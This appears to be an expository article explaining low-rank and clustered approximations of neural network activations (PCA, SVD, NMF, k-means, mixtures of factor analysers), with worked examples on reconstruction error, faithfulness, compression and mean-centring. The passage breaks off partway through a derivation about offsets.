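# Low-rank and clustered approximations of neural network activations, and how faithful they are

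## What does it mean to approximate a layer's activations?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. One image can produce a hundred thousand activations in a single layer, but they tend to rise and fall together, so a much shorter description can often reproduce them fairly well. A low-rank approximation rebuilds them as a weighted sum of a few fixed directions. A clustered approximation replaces each list of activations with the nearest of a few typical lists. Researchers use both kinds to explain what a network has learned and to make networks smaller and faster. Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

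### From images to a matrix

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of number grids called channels. A colour photograph has three, one each for red, green and blue. The layer's weights are grouped into small blocks called kernels. As Dumoulin and Visin explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), a kernel slides across the input, and at each location the layer multiplies every kernel element by the input number it overlaps and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. If the input has several channels, the kernel has a slice for each, and the layer adds the slices' results together. Each kernel produces one feature map, so a layer with 64 kernels outputs 64 channels.

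Most convolutional networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so activations after a ReLU are never negative.

Training makes a layer's channels useful jointly, so the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers the picture of each channel as a detector for one thing, say fur or wheels, only as an intuition. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) assumes that information about one concept is spread over many channels. If so, the natural unit to look for is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across all the channels, which matrix methods can find.

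Those methods need a matrix, but a convolutional layer outputs a four-dimensional array with n images, h × w positions and c channels. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the c numbers at each position as a vector describing the part of the image that feeds into it. They stack these vectors as rows to form the activation matrix A, with n·h·w rows and c columns. For example, ResNet-50, an image classifier from He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid in its last convolutional stage. A hundred images therefore give 100 × 7 × 7 = 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns, about ten million numbers. This flattening changes no values, and anyone who keeps track of the row order can fold the matrix back into feature maps.

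The matrix can also be built from averaged activations instead of raw feature maps. After its last convolutional stage, ResNet-50 averages each channel over all 49 positions, a step called global average pooling, and a final linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into scores for 1,000 classes. Using the averages gives one row per image, so 100 images produce 100 rows instead of 4,900, but it discards position. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, factorises the feature maps before pooling and so can locate a concept within the image. CRAFT, a related explanation method, works after pooling, so its concepts have no location.

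### Rank, error and the general form

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions needed to build its rows. Suppose a layer with three channels produces the rows (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 3). Each row is a weighted sum of two directions, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights are 2 and 0 for the first row, 1 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 3 for the third, so the matrix has rank 2. Adding a fourth row, (1, 2.1, 0), raises the rank to 3 because no weighted sum of the two directions gives it exactly, even though (1, 2, 0) differs from it by only 0.1 in one entry.

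Real activations are more like the four-row matrix. They may use nearly every available direction and still lie close to a matrix that uses few. Whatever the network, a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. ResNet-50's pooled activations for 100 images have rank 100 at most, so a low rank in a small sample is weak evidence about the layer.

The Frobenius norm is the usual measure of how close a rebuilt matrix is to the original. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the square root of the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The reconstruction error is the norm of the difference between the two matrices. In the toy example, they differ in one entry, by 0.1, so the absolute error is 0.1. Dividing that by the original matrix's norm, about 9.7, gives a relative error of about 1%.

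Nearly all the approximations of interest share one form:

A ≈ U V^T + offset

V is the dictionary, with one column of c entries for each of the k directions or cluster centres. Each row of U holds k codes, which give the amount of each dictionary column in the corresponding row of A. The offset is a fixed vector, usually the mean activation, that the method adds to every row; some methods omit it. For the 100 images above, k = 20 would require 98,000 codes, 40,960 dictionary entries and 2,048 numbers for the offset, or about 141,000 numbers instead of ten million. Whether 20 directions are enough has to be tested.

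Fel and colleagues show that the main methods all minimise the squared Frobenius norm of A − U V^T, under different restrictions. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires U and V to have no negative entries. The clustering method k-means is also a low-rank approximation, with very strict codes. Each row of U must have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every row of activations is replaced by a copy of one centre.

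We fit the dictionary once, on a sample of inputs called calibration data. After that, the dictionary stays fixed, and we compute only new codes for each new image.

### Why activations differ from weights

Engineers can also apply low-rank approximation to a layer's weights. A weight matrix is fixed once training ends, so it can be factorised without any input data, whereas an activation matrix exists only for a particular set of inputs.

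That dependence can be an advantage. *Efficient and Accurate Approximations of Nonlinear Convolutional Networks* (2014) gives two reasons why a layer's responses, before the ReLU, lie near a low-rank subspace. The filters are themselves close to low rank, and each one acts on a small patch of the input, where values are correlated. Only the first reason is visible in the weights. *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites numerical evidence that the product of a layer's inputs and weights is often closer to low rank than the weights alone.

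Activations that are low-rank before a ReLU may not be low-rank after it. For example, the response rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie along one direction, so together they have rank 1. The ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2. It therefore matters whether a study takes its activations before or after the ReLU.

*Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalle, Rudkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of target matters in practice. The conventional approach looks for compressed weights W′ that minimise the Frobenius norm of W − W′. Kalle and colleagues instead minimise the norm of (W − W′) Σ^(1/2), where the matrix Σ records how strongly the layer's inputs vary, and vary together, over real data. This norm equals the average change in the layer's output, so an error in a weight counts for more when the inputs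 it multiplies tend to be large. If the inputs were uncorrelated and all of the same size, Σ would be the identity matrix and the two criteria would agree. Kalle and colleagues cut the parameter count of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, by a factor of 1.77 with each method, without retraining. Accuracy was 30.2% when they matched the weights and 63.3% when they matched the outputs.

The drawback is that the result is only as good as the sample. Kalle and colleagues also tested this, on networks trained to classify the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Input statistics from the related CIFAR-100 dataset worked about as well as those from CIFAR-10. Statistics from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, worked somewhat less well, which they attributed to the different image resolution. These results are fairly reassuring for related datasets, but they don't establish what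 happens on inputs unlike anything in the sample. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which models the activations of language models with cluster centres and a small low-rank subspace around each, notes that a good fit to the regions covered by the training text does not guarantee low error in other regions.

### Two different questions

People easily confuse two ways of judging an approximation. Reconstruction error measures how far the approximated activations are from the real ones. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, means that the rest of the network still gives the same output when it receives the approximated activations.

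To state the second question exactly, cut the network in two at the chosen layer. Call the first part h, which turns an input x into activations, and the second part g, which turns activations into an output. The whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Now put the approximation at the cut. An encoder E computes the codes, and a decoder D rebuilds the activations from them. The altered network is

f′(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))

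*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up to define reconstruction error and fidelity error. Reconstruction error is the root-mean-square distance between h(x) and D(E(h(x))), measured at the cut without involving g. Fidelity error is the same kind of distance between f(x) and f′(x), measured at the output.

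Zhang and colleagues had already run this cut-and-replace test on convolutional networks and scored it in two ways. One score is the share of images for which the original and altered networks predict the same label. The other adds up the absolute changes in the class score and divides by the total size of the original scores. The label-based score is less sensitive because it ignores any change too small to change the predicted label. Both scores take the original network as the standard, so an approximation that fixed some of its errors would count as less faithful. That is right for explanation but perhaps not for compression, where the user cares about accuracy on the task.

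The size of an error in the activations can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Suppose g computes a score from two channels, as ten times the first plus zero times the second. An error of 0.1 in the first channel shifts the score by 1, while an error of 5 in the second leaves it unchanged, even though the second error is fifty times larger in the Frobenius norm. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) applies the same idea to compression, keeping a direction only if the data activate it and the output depends on it. Reconstruction error reflects only the first condition.

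Kůr and colleagues prove, however, that fidelity error is at most the reconstruction error multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of g, which is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in its input. In the two-channel case that constant is 10. A perfect reconstruction is therefore perfectly faithful, but if the constant is large, a small reconstruction error can still produce a large fidelity error. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of imperfect reconstruction in a trained classifier, ResNet-34. They took images it labelled correctly and replaced its activations with CRAFT's reconstructions of them. Accuracy on the class "Train" fell from 100% to 40%.

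### What explanation and compression each need

For explanation, the directions must be few and people must be able to understand them. Zhang and colleagues ask for both interpretability and fidelity, and warn that increasing one can reduce the other. Bhusal and colleagues likewise want a handful of dominant concepts to account for most of a prediction. Speed matters little for this purpose, since a method like ICE runs the full first half of the network before it factorises anything. For compression, nobody needs to understand the directions, but the network must be able to use them without first computing the full activations, because that would cancel the saving. In practice, this means replacing one layer with two thinner ones. The final convolution in ResNet-50 maps 512 channels to 2,048 at each position, which requires 512 × 2,048 weights, a little over a million. Using 100 directions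 reduces this to 100 × (512 + 2,048) = 256,000 weights, with about a quarter of the multiplications.

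## How are low-rank and clustered approximations computed?

Fel and colleagues formulate every method as minimising ‖A − U V^T‖², the squared Frobenius norm of the error. The methods place different restrictions on U and V, so their computations differ. A method with an offset first subtracts it from every row of A.

| Method | Allowed codes U | Allowed dictionary V | How a new row gets its codes |
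|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | any numbers | columns of length 1, at right angles | multiply the row by V |
| NMF | no negative numbers | no negative numbers | solve a small least-squares problem |
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | any numbers | find the nearest centre |

The restrictions also determine how hard the problem is. PCA can be solved exactly with ordinary linear algebra. NMF and k-means are NP-hard, as Udell and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Software for these two methods starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, an answer that no small change would improve even though a better one exists.

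*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) also includes archetypal analysis, which restricts every dictionary column to a weighted average of real activation vectors. Sparse autoencoders fit the scheme too. Unlike low-rank methods, they use a neural network to compute the codes, and their dictionary usually has more columns than the layer has channels. Each activation vector uses only a few of those columns.

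### The singular value decomposition and PCA

Suppose a layer has two channels and two image positions, and its activation matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). We want the single direction that best reproduces both rows.

The first step is to compute A^T A, a square matrix with one row and one column per channel. Its entry for channels i and j is the product of the two activations, summed over all rows of A, so it is large when the channels tend to be active together. In the example, its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5). The size of A^T A depends only on the number of channels, so for the last stage of ResNet-50 it has 2,048 × 2,048 entries whether the calibration data contain a hundred images or a million. Software can add it up batch by batch without storing all of A.

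The second step is to find the eigenvectors of A^T A, which are the directions v that the matrix scales without turning, so that A^T A v = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Because A^T A is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If v has length 1, λ equals the squared length of Av, which is the energy of the activations along v. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalues add up to 10, the sum of the squares of all four activations.

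The last step, truncation, keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of V. The codes are U = AV, and the reconstruction is A V V^T. The matrix V V^T is a projection that moves each row of A to the nearest point in the span of these k eigenvectors. With k = 1, both rows of the example move to (1.5, 1.5), and the squared error is 1, which equals the eigenvalue of the dropped direction.

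The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same directions. It writes A as P Σ V^T, where P and V each have columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the example, the singular values are 3 and 1. Truncating the SVD means keeping only the k largest singular values and the matching columns of P and V.

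Power iteration finds an eigenvector of A^T A by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by A^T A. Udell and colleagues recount that Harold Hotelling used it in his 1933 paper on PCA, where it converged in three rounds. In the example, the starting vector (1, 0) becomes (5, 4), then (41, 40), then (365, 364), and its direction approaches (1, 1). For large matrices, randomised algorithms compute only the top k singular values and directions, which takes much less computation than the full decomposition when k is small.

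PCA is the same computation after subtracting the mean activation from each row. The eigenvalues then measure variance instead of energy, and the difference can matter a lot for activations.

### Why nothing of the same rank does better

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to A in the Frobenius norm than the rank-k truncated SVD of A. Udell and colleagues give most of a short proof. Rotations leave the norm unchanged, so the problem reduces to approximating the diagonal matrix Σ, and they take it as obvious that the best approximation keeps the largest entries.

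Suppose someone proposes a different approximation of rank k. All its rows lie in some k-dimensional subspace. For each row of A, the closest point in that subspace is its perpendicular projection, so we can assume the proposal uses those projections. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared error is then the total energy of A minus the energy that the subspace captures. The best approximation is therefore the one whose subspace captures the most energy. That energy is

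s₁σ₁² + s₂σ₂² + … + s_cσ_c²

where s_i is the squared length of the i-th singular direction after projection onto the subspace, and any missing singular values count as zero. Projection can't lengthen a vector, so each s_i lies between 0 and 1. Together they add up to k, the dimension of the subspace. The sum is largest when the k largest singular values each get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, which happens when the subspace contains exactly the top k singular directions. The squared error is then the sum of the remaining σ_i².

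*Rethinking Decoders for Transformer-based Semantic Segmentation* (Wen and Li, 2024) expresses the same equivalence in terms of variance. For centred data, the orthogonal directions that give the least squared error are those that retain the most variance.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the rows used in the fit, so a different subspace of the same dimension could do better on new images.

The theorem also concerns only the product U V^T. Replacing U with UG and V^T with G⁻¹V^T, for any invertible k × k matrix G, leaves the product unchanged, so the theorem doesn't determine the individual directions. PCA picks one factorization by requiring the directions to be orthogonal and ordering them by variance. But when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the two directions freely within the plane they share, even though the subspace may be stable.

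PCA allows negative numbers in both the codes and the reconstructions. In the two-row example, the codes along the second direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Rocchi and colleagues write that codes are non-negative in all the formulations they list, but the right-angle condition they give for one of them does not ensure this. Fel and colleagues point out that because PCA's reconstructions can be negative, it can rebuild activations that could never occur after a ReLU.

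### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF allows no negative entries, so each row is a sum of directions in which none can cancel part of another. The activations must also be non-negative, which a ReLU ensures. NMF normally has no offset, because subtracting the mean would make some entries negative.

The restriction rules out the eigenvector solution, but the two factors can be optimized in turn. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) explains that fixing either U or V makes the problem convex in the other, so every local minimum is a global one. An algorithm can therefore alternate between improving the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The error never rises, and the process eventually reaches a local minimum of the joint problem.

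Block coordinate descent, the approach that the popular software library scikit-learn uses, takes smaller steps still. It updates one column at a time. Let u_j and v_j be the j-th columns of U and V, and let R be what remains of A after subtracting the contributions of all the other columns. The updates are

v_j ← max(0, R^T u_j / ‖u_j‖²)
u_j ← max(0, R v_j / ‖v_j‖²)

The formulas hold because, with everything else fixed, the squared error is a separate parabola in each entry of the column. The fraction is the entry's value at the lowest point of that parabola. If this value is negative, the best allowed value is zero.

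The dictionary we end up with can depend on the order of the updates, as the same two rows, (2, 1) and (1, 2), show. Suppose we set k = 2 and start with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), giving the first row the codes (1, 0) and the second row (0, 1). If we update the dictionary first, its directions become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which treats each image position as a separate pattern. If we update the codes first, the directions stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which treats each channel as a separate pattern. Both dictionaries reconstruct the rows perfectly, as do other pairs of directions, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3).

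The non-negative combinations of the dictionary columns form a cone, and any dictionary whose cone contains all the rows can reproduce them exactly. Real activations rarely allow an exact fit, but Rocchi and colleagues stress that many different dictionaries can still reconstruct them equally well, so we can't use the error to determine which one is meaningful. This is a bigger problem for explanation, where people interpret each direction, than for compression, where only the product matters.

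The starting point also affects how good the fit is. Scikit-learn starts NMF from a randomised SVD. This is sensible because the SVD already finds the best subspace, though an implementation must first deal with its negative entries. When Udell and colleagues fitted a low-rank model to census data, an SVD start led to a substantially lower final error than any of five random starts. The experiment didn't involve NMF or activations, so it supports the general idea more than any specific prediction about them. For ordinary PCA, the starting point doesn't matter in practice, because alternating updates can stall only at unstable points and so reach the best answer.

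In CRAFT, an explanation method, Fel and colleagues take the calibration data for each class from all the images that the network assigns to it. They include wrongly assigned images because correctly classified images alone would hide some of the network's biases and failures. They cut random crops from these images, run them through the network, average the activations over positions and factorise the resulting matrix.

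### Coding a new image with NMF

PCA finds the codes for a new image with one matrix multiplication. NMF has to solve a non-negative least-squares problem,

minimise ‖h(x) − u V^T‖² over all u ≥ 0

where h(x) is the new activation vector and u is its row of k codes.

Solving the ordinary least-squares problem and then setting any negative codes to zero can give a poor answer, because the remaining codes are not adjusted to make up for the change. Suppose the dictionary contains (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the new activations are (3, 0). Ordinary least squares gives the codes 2 and −1, which reproduce (3, 0) exactly. Setting the −1 to zero gives the reconstruction (4, 2), with a squared error of 5. The best non-negative codes are 1.2 and 0, which give (2.4, 1.2) and a squared error of 1.8.

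The non-negativity restriction makes the codes a non-linear function of the activations, although the reconstruction is still a linear function of the codes. The non-linearity complicates methods that trace a code back to the pixels responsible for it, because they need the derivative of the codes with respect to the activations. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues get this derivative by differentiating the conditions that any optimal codes must satisfy, which avoids retracing each step of the solver. This requires some quantities that scikit-learn doesn't compute, so they wrote their own solver. Using a pseudo-inverse of the dictionary would be simpler, but it would ignore the non-negativity restriction.

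### k-means

The codes in k-means are one-hot, with a single 1 per row. The algorithm repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each row to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the rows assigned to it.

These steps alternately update U and V. The first finds the best one-hot codes for the current centres. The second finds the best centres for the current codes, because the average of a set of rows is the point with the least total squared distance to them. Neither step can increase the error.

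Suppose the rows are (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and the initial centres are the first two rows. In the first round, (2, 0) is alone in its cluster and the other three rows form a cluster with average (1/3, 4/3). The squared error is about 5.3. In the second round, (1, 0) is closer to (2, 0) than to (1/3, 4/3), so it switches cluster. The centres move to (1.5, 0) and (0, 2), and the squared error falls to 2.5. A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

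Here the result happens to be the best possible, but Udell and colleagues warn that a careless choice of starting centres can lead to an error arbitrarily far above the optimum. The standard remedy is k-means++, which picks the first centre at random from the rows. It spreads the centres out by picking each further one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. On average, the final error is within a factor of order log k of the optimum.

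One-hot codes are very compact but less expressive. With k = 20, the 4,900 rows of the ResNet-50 example need only 4,900 cluster labels, while PCA or NMF needs 98,000 code values. Fel and colleagues observe that k-means can't describe an activation as a combination of concepts, because each row can belong to only one cluster. A patch that contains both fur and a wheel is matched poorly unless it has a cluster centre of its own.

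### How k-means compares with PCA and NMF

Although k-means uses k centres, they span at most k − 1 dimensions around the mean. To see why, let m_j be the j-th centre, n_j the number of rows in its cluster, and μ the mean of all rows. Each centre is the average of its cluster, so averaging the centres in proportion to cluster size gives back the overall mean:

n₁m₁ + … + n_km_k = (n₁ + … + n_k) μ

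Rearranging gives n₁(m₁ − μ) + … + n_k(m_k − μ) = 0, so any one of the k differences from the mean can be computed from the others. Two centres therefore always lie on a line through the mean, and three lie in a plane that contains it. In the four-row example, the mean (0.75, 1) is halfway between the centres (1.5, 0) and (0, 2).

Once the mean is subtracted, the k-means reconstruction has rank at most k − 1, so by the Eckart–Young theorem, PCA with k − 1 directions can't have a larger error than k-means on the same rows. In the example, PCA with one direction leaves a squared error of about 0.96, against 2.5 for k-means with two centres. However, PCA uses more information per row, since it stores a full number where k-means stores only a label.

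K-means is even more closely related to NMF. One-hot codes contain no negative numbers, and neither do the cluster centres of non-negative activations, so k-means on post-ReLU activations is NMF with an extra restriction. Published accounts disagree about the restriction. Fel and colleagues, citing a 2005 paper by Chris Ding, Xiaofeng He and Horst Simon, say that NMF becomes equivalent to k-means if the dictionary is orthogonal, which they write as V V^T = I. Udell and colleagues instead require the codes to be orthogonal.

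The algebra supports Udell and colleagues. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a non-zero entry in both, because otherwise their dot product would be positive. If the columns of U are orthogonal, each row of A uses at most one dictionary entry, which clusters the rows. If the columns of V are orthogonal instead, each channel belongs to at most one dictionary entry, which clusters the channels but still lets a row mix several entries. The condition V V^T = I is also impossible whenever k is smaller than the number of channels, because V V^T has rank at most k.

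Orthogonal codes alone don't quite give k-means, because they still allow rows in the same cluster to have codes of different sizes. Udell and colleagues therefore describe the result as a set of rays from the origin. The four example rows lie on two such rays, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so NMF with orthogonal codes reproduces them exactly, while k-means leaves an error of 2.5. K-means also requires all the non-zero codes in a column to be equal. The difference could matter for activations, where two patches may show the same pattern at different strengths.

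### A separate subspace for each cluster

Subspace clustering combines clustering with low-rank approximation. It fits a separate low-rank subspace to each cluster rather than one set of directions to all the data, so it also captures the variation within clusters that k-means leaves out. Udell and colleagues describe one version, in which the algorithm assigns each row to the subspace that reproduces it best, refits every subspace to its assigned rows, and repeats.

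The mixture of factor analysers is a probabilistic model in the same spirit. It treats an activation vector x from cluster j as

x = μ_j + W_j z + ε

The vector μ_j is the centre of cluster j, and the r columns of the matrix W_j are the main directions in which that cluster varies around its centre. The vector z holds r coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ε is noise that is independent in each channel.

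*From Directions to Regions* applies this model to transformer language models. K-means sets the initial centres, and gradient descent then adjusts the centres, directions, noise levels and cluster weights together to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

To rebuild an activation vector x, the method computes the probability that x came from each cluster. For each cluster j, it estimates the coordinates z from the difference between x and the cluster's centre μ_j, and rebuilds the vector as μ_j + W_j z. It then averages these reconstructions, weighted by the probabilities. The matrix of reconstructed vectors still has the form U V^T, with a dictionary that contains every centre and every local direction. If one cluster has nearly all the probability for a vector, that vector's row effectively uses only r + 1 dictionary columns. Different rows use different columns, so the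 whole matrix need not have low rank.

The researchers trained 12 of these mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activation vectors per mixture. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, with ten directions per cluster. They measured the mean squared error on 10 million vectors from Wikipedia text and compared it with the errors of k-means and public sparse autoencoders. The table gives the errors for the smallest and largest models. Activation sizes differ between layers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

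| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, 1,000 clusters | k-means, 1,000 | Mixture, 32,000 clusters | k-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

With the same number of clusters, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture. That comparison favours the mixture, which has eleven dictionary columns for each one in k-means. But even with fewer columns, the mixture did at least as well. With 1,000 clusters, and so 11,000 columns, it matched or slightly beat k-means with 32,000 centres at every layer. Adding local directions therefore seems to be a better use of the dictionary than adding centres, though it requires ten extra numbers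 per row.

*From Directions to Regions* reports lower errors for sparse autoencoders than for the mixtures at only two of the four layers, although it describes the autoencoders as more accurate in all settings. At Gemma's layer 18, the largest mixture was slightly more accurate. At Llama's layer 8, the sparse autoencoder had several times the error of the mixtures and a higher error than k-means. The autoencoders came from other projects, so differences in training may explain some of these results.

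In a second test in the same paper, the researchers examined what information the centres and the local directions each contain. They looked for the parts of an activation that carry a certain piece of information, intervened on them, and checked whether the model's answers changed as predicted. For facts about places, such as a city's continent, Gemma's centres alone did about as well as the full mixture. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions.

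A single factor analyser, with one centre and the same small number of directions, reached only 35% on the multiple-choice task. The researchers take this as evidence that clusters are necessary for complex information. PCA also has no clusters, but it scored 78% for Gemma and beat the mixture for Llama, 74% to 71%, which weakens that evidence. The single analyser may have failed mainly because it had too few directions.

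It is unclear how far any of this applies to convolutional networks. Their activations after a ReLU include many exact zeros and no negative values, which a model built from smooth, symmetrical distributions doesn't capture.

### Choosing the number of components

All these methods need a value for k. Reconstruction error alone can't determine it, because the error never increases when you add a direction to PCA or a centre to the best k-means solution.

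When the aim is compression, k must be small enough that the approximation takes less space than the original. For example, replacing ResNet-50's final convolution with two thinner layers saves weights only if k is below about 410. Within such a limit, Udell and colleagues suggest fitting the model at several values of k, recording the error and compression for each, and choosing the smallest model with an acceptable error.

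PCA makes it easy to compare values of k because its solutions are nested, so the best 20 directions are the first 20 of the best 21. One decomposition gives the error for every k, and also the smallest k that keeps a chosen share of the energy or variance. In the two-row example, one direction keeps 9 of the 10 units of energy. NMF and k-means need a new fit for each k, and adding one component can change all the others.

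Several rules of thumb help find the point where extra components stop being worthwhile. The elbow method is to plot the error against k and choose the k where the curve bends. For example, in the mixtures for Gemma's layer 18, going from 1,000 to 8,000 clusters cut the squared error by 14%, but going from 8,000 to 32,000 cut it by only 4%. The curve often has no sharp bend, so choosing k becomes a matter of judgement. Horn's parallel analysis is a more principled method, which fits the same model to synthetic noise and stops adding components when the real data yield no more improvement than the noise does.

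Cross-validation tests the model on data it hasn't seen. With PCA, holding out whole images can't reveal that k is too large, because the directions are nested and a larger k reconstructs every new image at least as well. Hiding individual entries of the matrix and predicting them from the rest can reveal it, because a model with too many directions fits noise in the visible entries and predicts the hidden ones badly. Udell and colleagues tried this on synthetic 300 × 300 matrices with a true rank of 3 and large errors added to 5% of the entries. The error on hidden entries was lowest at k = 3, however many entries they hid.

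The singular values of a layer's activations usually decrease gradually, with no cutoff that marks a true rank. The right rank k therefore depends on how much error the network, or the person reading the explanation, can tolerate.

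## What do the mean, the bias and the normalisation layers change?

PCA, NMF and k-means minimise squared error, so their results depend on the units of each channel. PCA and NMF also depend on where zero lies, because their directions start at the origin. K-means does not, because moving every point and centre by the same amount leaves the distances unchanged. An offset moves the zero point, and normalisation layers change both the zero point and the units.

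### How a layer absorbs an offset

Let y be a convolutional layer's output at one position, before the ReLU, and let ȳ be the mean output over the calibration data. PCA subtracts ȳ, projects the result with the matrix M = V V^T, and adds ȳ back:

M(y − ȳ) + ȳ = My + (I − M)ȳ

Here I is the identity matrix. The last term doesn't depend on the input, so we can compute it once and store it as a bias. *Efficient and Accurate Approximations of Nonlinear Convolutional Networks* uses this bias in its faster replacement for a convolutional layer. If the layer already has a bias, this term adds no work when the network runs.

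The term (I − M)ȳ is the part of the mean that lies outside the span of the kept directions. If the span contains ȳ, the term is zero and the offset has no effect. For a fixed M, this term is the constant that minimises the squared error, because the best constant is the average of the residual y − My, which is (I − M)ȳ.

This changes if we measure the error after the ReLU. Rebuilding a response of −3 as −1 then causes no error, since both become zero, but rebuilding 3 as 1 leaves an error of 2. *Efficient and Accurate Approximations* therefore refits M and the bias together. It gives each response a target z, which can differ from y where the ReLU would remove the difference, and alternates between updating the targets and updating M and the bias. The new bias is z̄ − Mȳ, where z̄ is the mean target.

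An offset can also be treated as an extra dictionary column whose code is fixed at 1 in every row, as Udell and colleagues do. A reconstruction with k directions and an offset can therefore have rank k + 1. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) similarly appends a constant 1 to every activation vector, so that adding a bias and subtracting a mean both become matrix multiplications.

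### Four activations with and without an offset

Suppose a layer with two channels produces the activations (4, 1), (5, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 5). Their energy is 17 + 29 + 17 + 29 = 92. If these activations are the rows of A, then A^T A has rows (46, 28) and (28, 46). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 74, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 18. Keeping only the first direction leaves a squared error of 18 and rebuilds both (4, 1) and (1, 4) as (2.5, 2.5), although they show opposite patterns.

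The mean is (3, 3). Subtracting it gives (1, −2), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−1, 2), whose squares add up to 20, the variance. The eigenvectors are the same as before, but now (1, −1)/√2 has the larger eigenvalue, 18, and (1, 1)/√2 has 2. Keeping only (1, −1)/√2 and adding the mean back leaves an error of 2. Since this direction is perpendicular to the mean, Mȳ is zero and the new bias is the mean, (3, 3).

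| Approximation | (4, 1) becomes | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | (3, 3) | 20 |
| One direction, no offset | (2.5, 2.5) | 18 |
| One direction, mean as offset | (4.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| k-means, two centres | (4.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| NMF, one component | (2.5, 2.5) | 18 |
| NMF, two components | (4, 1) | 0 |

K-means matches centred PCA here because its two centres, (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5), are the two points to which PCA moves the data. NMF reaches zero error because the data has only two channels, and two components can reproduce any non-negative data of that size. Two directions from an uncentred SVD can do the same.

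### Energy and variance

The single direction without an offset captures 74 of the 92 units of energy, or 80%. Its error of 18 units is 90% of the variance, so the same fit accounts for only 10% of the variance. The mean alone would capture 72 units, or 78% of the energy, even though it is the same for every activation.

Honeine (2014) shows in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* that variance equals energy minus n‖ȳ‖², where n is the number of rows and ȳ is their mean. In the example, this is 92 − 4 × 18 = 20. The larger the mean, the easier it is to capture a high share of the energy, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless we know whether it is a share of energy or of variance. For example, *Efficient and Accurate Approximations* reports "PCA energy", but its percentages are shares of variance because it subtracts the mean first.

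Software can also hide whether the mean has been subtracted. Honeine points out that in the statistics language R, the function `princomp` subtracts the mean because it works from the covariance matrix, while `svd` decomposes the data as they are. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, compared the two computations on a small dataset of flower measurements. The two-dimensional plots had very similar shapes, but most of the points were in different positions.

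### How much an offset is worth

Honeine proves that the eigenvalues before and after centring interlace, meaning that the j-th centred eigenvalue lies between the j-th and the (j + 1)-th uncentred ones. Since the error is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, we can compare the two methods at any k. Write C(k) for the error of k directions with the mean as offset, and N(k) for the error of k directions with no offset. Then

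C(k + 1) ≤ N(k + 1) ≤ C(k) ≤ N(k)

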